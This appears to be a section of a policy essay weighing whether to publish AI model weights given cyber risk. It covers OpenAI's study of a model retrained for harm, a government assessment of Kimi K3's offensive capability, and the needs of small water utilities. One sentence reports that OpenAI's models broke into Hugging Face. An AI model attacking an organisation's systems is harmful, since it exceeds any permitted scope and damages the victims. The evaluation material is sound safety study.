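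The extra training raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model. Every model tested, including o3, scored zero on five cyber ranges unless the testers gave hints. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. That many tries might be practical on a private copy of a program, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

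OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level below "Critical", in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the original model.

This was the right kind of test for an irreversible release because it measured the model that a determined attacker could make, not the one OpenAI was publishing. But it was incomplete. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their harness was simple and that their training puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The weights are also still available, and people can now run them with the much better harnesses of late 2026, which no test in August 2025 could have used. A developer that publishes weights has to leave a safety margin for tools that nobody has built yet, while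 the developer of a hosted model can test again when those tools appear.

The result is also dated in another way, since a developer whose model scores zero on every range can easily decide whether to release it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. If he is right, the developer of a highly capable model would need the low-uplift argument before publishing its weights.

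### Kimi K3 and the shrinking lag

Governments had a chance to examine a much stronger model in July 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

| Test | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
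|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step corporate range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models. But it had finished the corporate range once, so the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. The American models were tested with some safeguards switched off, so their results reflect more capability than a member of the public would get from them.

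The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. They reported no results for a version retrained to do harm, which was the main focus of OpenAI's study. This was little evidence for a decision that nobody could reverse. It also isn't clear who could have acted if the results had been worse. Zhang observes that government bodies recognise limits on open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for imposing them. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

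Kimi K3 was part of a wider trend of open-weight models catching up with closed ones. In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models it had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed as well on short tasks as closed models from that February, and as well on cyber ranges as one from the previous November.

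AISI cautioned that this lag didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's April jump. If the same lag had applied, an open model would have matched it between August and November. In Booz Allen's October index, the best Chinese model, which people can run themselves, was still 16 points behind Mythos's original score for carrying out an intrusion. So open models seem to be taking at least as long to match this jump as the longest lag in AISI's range, though a single index is weak evidence.

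### Small utilities without access

One objection to limited release is that it protects the organisations that are already best protected. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* reports that more than 97% of American public water systems serve small or rural populations, and that many are below what the security specialist Wendy Nather called the "cyber poverty line". Even if all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations had been water systems, they would have been about one in 700 of the country's water systems. Anthropic concedes that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

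When a small utility's suppliers have access to the model, the utility benefits because they can find and fix flaws in their products. The utility couldn't examine the software in its controllers anyway, and one repair by the manufacturer can protect thousands of sites. But supplier access doesn't fix a controller that someone has left open to the internet with a weak password, which was the weakness the attackers in the August advisory looked for.

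But a small utility needs somebody with the time to fix that problem, and doesn't need Mythos to find it either. The Aspen Institute cites a survey in which 52% of full-time water operators planned to retire within ten years. Giving such a utility a model that reports hundreds of flaws might leave it, like the open-source maintainers, with a long list and nobody to work through it. In testimony to Congress about rural water, Tisdale recommended that the EPA develop AI tools for small utilities and that Congress pay for "circuit riders", specialists who travel from one utility to the next. The two proposals fit together well, because a developer could vet a few hundred such specialists far more easily than 140,000 small water systems.

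### A delay of a few months

Holding back a model's weights may seem pointless if an open-weight model with the same abilities will soon appear. In the invented example, suppose an equally capable open model would appear in six months whatever the developer did. Publishing the weights would then account for six months of extra attacks ($300 million) instead of 24. The limit would rise from 4% to about 14%, and the developer with the 10% estimate could publish the weights.

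The calculation is correct for one developer but dangerous as a general rule because, as Jackson and colleagues warned, small contributions add up. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues urged developers in 2025 to consider absolute risk as well. The developer also has to be right about the six months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, a wide range for a decision that depends on the timing.

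AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, so a maintainer who handled them one after another could fix roughly nine to fifteen in 4 to 7 months. A waterworks could disconnect an exposed controller in an afternoon, but it couldn't replace its old equipment in those months. A few months are therefore useful if defenders can act in that time, but Anthropic's ledger gained 15 fixes in two months, which suggests that many can't. This favours limited release over keeping a model secret, because secrecy uses up the same months without helping anyone prepare.

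### Open models in defenders' hands

Open-weight models also have advantages for a utility. It can run one on its own computers, so plans of the plant never leave the building, and no company or government can withdraw the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge for countries that depend on American developers, after the events of June showed that access could disappear within days. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, open-weight models helped the company fend them off, according to The Decoder.

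Zhang doubts that such benefits outweigh the help to attackers, at least in the short term. A defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one to succeed, and the operators of the most important systems are often the ones who can least risk relying on an unreliable tool. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward the same view.

Neither side has measured the balance of harm and help for infrastructure. If a new release is judged by the harm it adds beyond existing open models, its benefits should be judged the same way. Any open model, even a year-old one, offers privacy and permanence, and Hugging Face managed with what was available in July. A small waterworks can also use an older model to help read its controller logs. The case for publishing a much more capable model depends on whether there is defensive work that older models can't do, and whether the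 people who need it done could get it through a vetted account instead.
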